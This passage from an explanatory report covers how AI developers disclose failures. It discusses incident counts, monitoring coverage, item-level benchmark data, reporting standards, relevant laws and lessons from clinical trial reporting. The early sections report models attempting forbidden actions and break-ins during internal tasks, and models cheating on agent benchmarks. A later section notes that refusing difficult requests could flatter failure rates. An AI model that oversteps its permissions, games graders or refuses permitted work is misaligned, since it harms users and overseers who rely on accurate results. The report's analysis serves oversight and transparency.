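These are reasons to withhold the transcript or the test, but seldom the count. A developer can state, without revealing a method, a customer or a prompt, that a model attempted something forbidden in 12 of 40,000 internal tasks, that two of the attempts caused lasting damage, and that monitoring caught nine of the 12. Anthropic's account of the four break-ins comes close to this. It explains how the tests went wrong and how many transcripts the company searched. Anthropic also notified the organisations affected.

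Developers sometimes have good reason not to publish a failure rate. If monitoring misses a certain kind of attack half the time, publishing that figure would help attackers choose what to try. It makes sense to show such a figure to outside reviewers instead and let them report whether it changed their conclusions. Anthropic did part of this for its risk report on Mythos Preview. It gave the redacted text to an internal team that tests its arguments, planned to give it to some external reviewers, and asked all of them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

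Unmarked omissions are a harder problem than redactions, which at least show readers that something is missing. The August report describes several of Anthropic's own mistakes, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for candour but asks whether it has silently omitted the worst mistakes. Readers can't tell from the August report, though a reviewer with access to the company's incident log could.

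### Developers who look harder can look worse

Developers choose their own tests, so a rate in one company's card can rarely be compared with a rate in another's. An outside tester can give every model the same tasks but has to watch for cheating. NIST warns that cheating on agent benchmarks is already becoming a problem for testers and may grow as models find new ways to cheat. A grader that doesn't detect the cheating counts it as a success, so a model can climb a leaderboard by cheating often.

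A well-guarded outside test does give each model the same opportunity to fail in view of the tester. Incident reports don't, because the number of failures a developer reports depends on how hard it looked. If a model handles $N$ tasks and fails on a share $p$ of them, and the developer examines a share $c$ of the tasks and recognises a share $s$ of the failures among those, the expected number of failures it finds is

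$$N\times p\times c\times s.$$

Suppose two developers each handle 100 million tasks. The first has one failure per million tasks, examines every task and recognises 90% of the failures, so it reports 90. The second has ten failures per million, examines 1% of tasks and recognises half of the failures in them, so it reports five. The second developer reports one-eighteenth as many failures even though its model fails ten times as often.

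Disclosure gives developers an incentive not to search for incidents. Anthropic had three incidents to disclose in July 2026 and four in September, and it found the fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. By its September system card, it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A competitor that never reviewed its old transcripts would have had nothing to announce and no reason to revise its risk estimate.

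Readers can correct for this if developers publish $c$ and $s$ along with the count. Dividing the first developer's 90 reports by $1\times0.9$ gives 100 failures, and dividing the second's five by $0.01\times0.5$ gives 1,000, which puts the two in the right order. The share examined is easy to state. To measure the share recognised, a developer can plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among the real ones and see how many its monitors catch, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. The second developer's estimate would also be rough because it is based on only five failures. A developer that found none could give only an upper bound, which would be about six failures per million tasks if it examined a million tasks and recognised half of the failures.

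## Proposals and laws on disclosing failures

When each developer decides for itself what to report, a developer that searches hard for failures and publishes them can look worse than one that barely looks. Shared reporting rules would remove much of this disadvantage. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several sets, and a few governments now require some disclosure by law.

### Proposals for fuller reporting

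Writing in *Science* in 2023, Burnell and colleagues set out four guidelines:

1. Break results down by any feature of the cases that might affect performance, and explain every decision to average.
2. Design benchmarks around specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each case with them.
3. Release every recorded result for every case, ideally separately for each run.
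4. Release the information about each case, including its labels.

Under the first guideline, system B's developer would have to report the 40% accuracy in its weak group. With the data released under the third and fourth guidelines, an outsider could find the weak group even if the developer had missed it. Burnell and colleagues add that results for each case are useful even without labels, because other researchers can add labels later if they can get the test data. They suggest that funders make release a condition of grants. They cite HELM, a language-model benchmark whose makers published results for every case, as a sign that release is feasible.

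Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, want item-level data to be released by default in one standard format. Their archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. In one of their examples, a test of simple deduction, a model reads, among other things, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to work out what Emily fears. The researchers grouped 1,000 such questions by the models' scores, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. All the questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and nearly all those with "wolf" into another. The models seem to have been partly favouring certain animals instead of reasoning, which nobody could have seen from their average scores.

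The usual objection is cost, but nobody has to run the models again, because the responses already exist once a test is over. Jiang and colleagues expect most of the work to be converting, checking and uploading files, though they concede that maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort from many groups.

Leaked test items are a more serious problem, since a model can train on any question testers publish. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can also use published questions to filter their training data, and that testers can hold some questions back or release them after a delay. But *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so testers may have to withhold a large share of each test. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme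 that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which it withholds from developers. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

A tester can also publish the score, group and severity for each case but keep the question private. Outsiders could then recompute B's accuracy in any labelled group, count its severe errors and calculate its CVaR. But they couldn't discover a group the tester hadn't labelled, such as the patients without chest drains.

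### Standards for dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most of its 28 criteria have a minimum level and a level for full credit. A report should state, for example, how many questions the test had, how many times the testers ran it, which safeguards were active and how uncertain the result is. It should also include a sample question and the result that would indicate a dangerous capability.

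A high score is the bad outcome in these tests, so the worst case is the model's highest-scoring run. STREAM therefore allows reports to give the maximum as well as the mean. In the paper's made-up example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. A report can earn full credit without plotting the full distribution over all runs, which is "encouraged, but not necessary".

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria assessed, but none met the other seven, which included giving a sample question. The study also shows how much the choice of format can affect a result. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers required them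 to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report stated that it used the single-answer format but not how this might affect the scores, so a reader could have concluded that the newer model was no more capable. (The test's makers published their recommended format only after the report came out.)

Detailed reports could help people who want to misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues propose leaving sensitive details out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body. ISED also distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes reporting tiers for biological safety tests. These arrangements protect a test's contents without hiding its results, although the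 public has to trust the intermediary.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes the proposal in this field that is closest to worst-group accuracy. It recommends that companies report how well their safeguards work in each category of biological risk and how often those safeguards block harmless requests. Without the second figure, a company could score perfectly by blocking everything.

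### Common formats and government guidance

*Evaluation Cards* combines existing data on models, benchmarks and test runs into one record, so developers don't have to fill in another form. Each score has a place in a hierarchy that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a "split" (such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test) and a scoring rule. B's weak group could appear as a split if someone had reported it separately. The cards flag missing settings, thin documentation, results from only one source and scores that disagree, so they are better at exposing gaps in reporting than failures.

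ISED's guidance, part of a series from members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, their methods' limitations and how far people checked automated scores. It doesn't ask them to report results for the worst-performing group or the number of severe errors. The network's best-practice document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It omits tests of how models tend to behave and most of the problems specific to testing agents, areas where many severe failures occur.

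The proposal closest to reporting a full failure distribution is a comment that Princeton University researchers sent to NIST in March 2026. They asked NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes, the distribution of failure severity, and how much each task's result varies between runs. NIST's draft already suggested that evaluators consider publishing results for each case and described releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* makes clear that any practices in the draft are voluntary.

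Adoption is limited so far. *Evaluation Cards* runs as a public website, and its makers are working to integrate it with Hugging Face. There is no good public evidence that a major developer has adopted STREAM. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has adopted AEF-1, a standard meant to keep outside assessments independent and transparent, but SecureBio also helped write it. Organisations that had no part in writing a standard are harder to persuade, particularly when the results could embarrass them.

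### A one-page disclosure for system B

The disclosure below combines these proposals for the hypothetical system B. The test results are the same as before, but the figures on other groups, training runs, repeated attempts and selection are invented for this example. Intervals and bounds are at 95% confidence, and those for groups are adjusted for comparing 20 groups.

| Line | System B | Existing proposal or extension |
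|---|---|---|
| Overall result | 9,500 of 10,000 cases right, 95.0% (94.6% to 95.4%) | Existing: ISED, McCaslin and colleagues |
| Worst groups, of 20 fixed in advance | Lowest: 40% of 500 cases right (34% to 47%). Next: 96% of 500 (92% to 98%) | Existing: Burnell and colleagues |
| Training runs | 1 of 22 runs scored below the bar of 90%; failure rate at most 19.8% | Existing: the recipe card |
| Repeated attempts | 1,000 random cases, five attempts each: 88% right every time, 10% sometimes, 2% never | Existing: Princeton University |
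| Failures by severity | 10 severe (0.05% to 0.18% of cases), 490 minor; two people rated each | Existing: Princeton University; the interval is an extension |
| Failures not seen | Any kind of failure absent from the test: at most 0.03% of uses | Extension, from the recipe card's bound on training runs |
| Selection | Four variants tried, winner chosen on separate data; no cases dropped; results on two other benchmarks attached | Existing: proposals to disclose the number of variants; the rest is partly an extension |
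| Examples | All 10 severe failures, and 20 drawn at random from the other 490 | Extension |
| Results for each case | Score, group and severity for all 10,000; full text of 500 | Existing: Jiang and colleagues; severity is an extension |

The second line shows that B is unsuitable for one group, and the fifth shows that about one use in 1,000 ends in a severe failure. The attempts show that in most of its unreliable cases B sometimes succeeds, so checking a case once before relying on B would not be enough. The bound on unseen failures assumes that future cases resemble the test cases.

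Small groups can produce false alarms, but the adjusted intervals prevent most of them. For system A, which has no weak group, the interval around the lowest group's score would probably include the system's overall accuracy of 95%. To limit false alarms, Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Gaming is harder to prevent. If B's developer merged the weak group with 1,500 other cases, the lowest score would rise from 40% to about 83%. The developer could also lower the bar for training runs until every run passed, or rate the ten severe failures as moderate. It helps to set the groups, bar and severity scale before the test, and to show results at several bars. ISED worries that an overly rigid reporting format would encourage gaming, because developers would learn exactly which numbers to improve.

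The randomly drawn failures partly protect against a developer hiding a weak group by merging it into a larger one. If the severe failures are spread across groups like the others, about 12 of the 20 minor failures would still come from the weak group. A reader who noticed that most of the examples came from the same hospital would know to check the results there. The developer has to publish the severe failures separately, because 20 failures drawn from all 500 would have a 66% chance of including none of the ten severe ones.

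Most of the page takes little work to produce. The repeated attempts add 4,000 to the original 10,000. If two people each spend five minutes on each of the 500 failures, rating them takes about 83 hours in total. Labelling the cases by group could take longer, but the benchmark's builders need to do it only once. The training runs are affordable for a small fine-tuned model but not for the largest models, whose developers could write "one run, failure rate unknown". That would still give customers who plan to retrain the model information they need.

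The main drawback for a developer may be lost business. A rival with the same weaknesses could publish only its 95% score and look better, so a developer has little reason to complete the page unless its rivals must do the same.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws or official guidelines requires disclosure of a failure distribution. Some require disclosure of parts of one, often to a regulator rather than the public.

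| Text | Applies from | Closest requirement | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Accuracy, including for specific groups | Customers and regulators |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Relevant test results, with random samples | EU AI Office |
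| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Summaries and results of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | The public and the state |
| US FDA guidance on medical devices | In use, but not binding | Results by sex, age, race and ethnicity | FDA, which publishes summaries |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring worst-group accuracy. Under Article 15, the instructions for use of a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, they must also cover any known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people. The technical documentation that providers keep for regulators must include accuracy for specific groups, without that qualification. B's provider would therefore have to document the 40% if the weak group were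 people B was meant to be used on. But the Act doesn't require an interval, a count of failures by severity or the results of other training runs. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories must give the EU AI Office all evaluation results relevant to a model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. For each evaluation, they must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks.

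Random samples are a good idea because they keep a developer from picking flattering results, but five are too few to show rare failures. Five random results from B would have a 77% chance of including no failures and a 99.5% chance of including none of the ten severe ones. Showing five randomly chosen failures would be much more informative for the same effort.

The code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. An appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out.

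California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. B's ten severe failures would be far below that threshold, and so would the harm from a model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time.

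SB 53 partly addresses the problem of hidden omissions. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's closely, sets a 72-hour deadline.

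The FDA published guidance on reporting device studies by sex in 2014 and by age, race and ethnicity in 2017. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, recommends testing performance in relevant subgroups and describing it to users. Companies don't have to follow guidance, although the FDA can ask for more data before it lets them sell a device. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020, and found that only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital choosing a device would have had only the summary.

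### How clinical trials report harms

Medicine has faced the same problem for much longer. A drug trial can show a clear average benefit while a few patients suffer serious side effects. *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* (Ioannidis et al., 2004) extended CONSORT, a widely used set of rules for reporting randomised trials, to side effects. Researchers updated this extension, CONSORT Harms, in 2022.

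The 2004 version has ten recommendations, several of which have direct equivalents for AI:

| CONSORT Harms | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Define the adverse events and how the trial graded them | Define failures and severity levels |
| Explain how the researchers looked for harms | State how many records the developer examined, and how |
| Report patients who withdrew because of harms | Report crashed attempts and discarded training runs |
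| Give the number of patients behind each analysis | Give the number of cases |
| Report the risk of each type of event, by severity | Report failures by type and severity |
| Describe any subgroup analyses | Report results by group |

Ioannidis and colleagues also list bad habits in trial reports that are familiar from AI reports. Some gave one total for all side effects regardless of severity, left out events below some frequency, or gave a mean with no information on extreme values. Others said only that a drug was "generally well tolerated", much as a developer might call its model "generally safe".

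The guidelines alone didn't fix this. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care Interventions* (Golder et al., 2016) reviewed studies that compared published and unpublished reports of the same research. The published versions left out between 43% and 100% of the adverse events, with a median of 64%. Many of them appeared after 2004, when CONSORT Harms was already available.

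Researchers report serious harms much more completely when the law requires a table of them. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, including a table of serious adverse events. Riveros and colleagues (2013) compared 202 trials that had results both on the website and in a journal. Serious adverse events were completely reported for 99% of the trials on the website and 63% in the journals. The same research teams had the same data for both, so the format and the legal duty probably explain most of the difference. However, the study covers only trials that posted their results.

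DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials that were legally due to report results. Only 41% had posted them by the one-year deadline, and 64% had by the time of the check. The FDA could fine sponsors but had not yet fined any. This suggests that a standard table would improve the reports AI developers file, but that a regulator would have to check whether they file them.

A clinical trial enrols a known number of patients, and its researchers follow them for a set period, so they can count harms against a clear total. But a developer may not know how many people used its model for medical advice, let alone what happened to them. CONSORT Harms is therefore a better template for reporting benchmark tests than for reporting failures in use.

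### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

The best evidence from AI is the follow-up to *Gender Shades*. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' face classifiers about a year later and added two more companies.

| Error rate on darker-skinned women | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
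| Amazon | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved greatly, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates like those in the original audit. The comparison isn't an experiment, since the companies differed in other ways and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before. The named companies may also have tuned their programs to the type of photographs in the audit. Even so, publishing one group's error rate was very likely a major reason for the improvement, because the companies had been able to see their overall error rates all along and had not made such a fix.

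Disclosing plans can also change what researchers report. From 2000, a US registry required large trials to declare their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that among large heart-disease trials funded by one government institute, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit before 2000, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Other things changed too, but a drop this large would be expected if researchers had previously been choosing which outcome to emphasise.

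Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons, surgeons and hospitals had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals operated on healthier patients, and that results for sicker patients got worse. An AI developer could similarly improve its published failure rate by making its model refuse difficult requests. A disclosure should therefore count refusals, for the same reason that GovAI wants to know how often safeguards block harmless requests.

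The Princeton researchers recommend the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for AI. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names, and those who report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. Anonymous reports are useful for learning what goes wrong across an industry, but a hospital choosing between two AI systems needs results that name the developer. Developers will be more willing to supply these if their competitors have to do the same.
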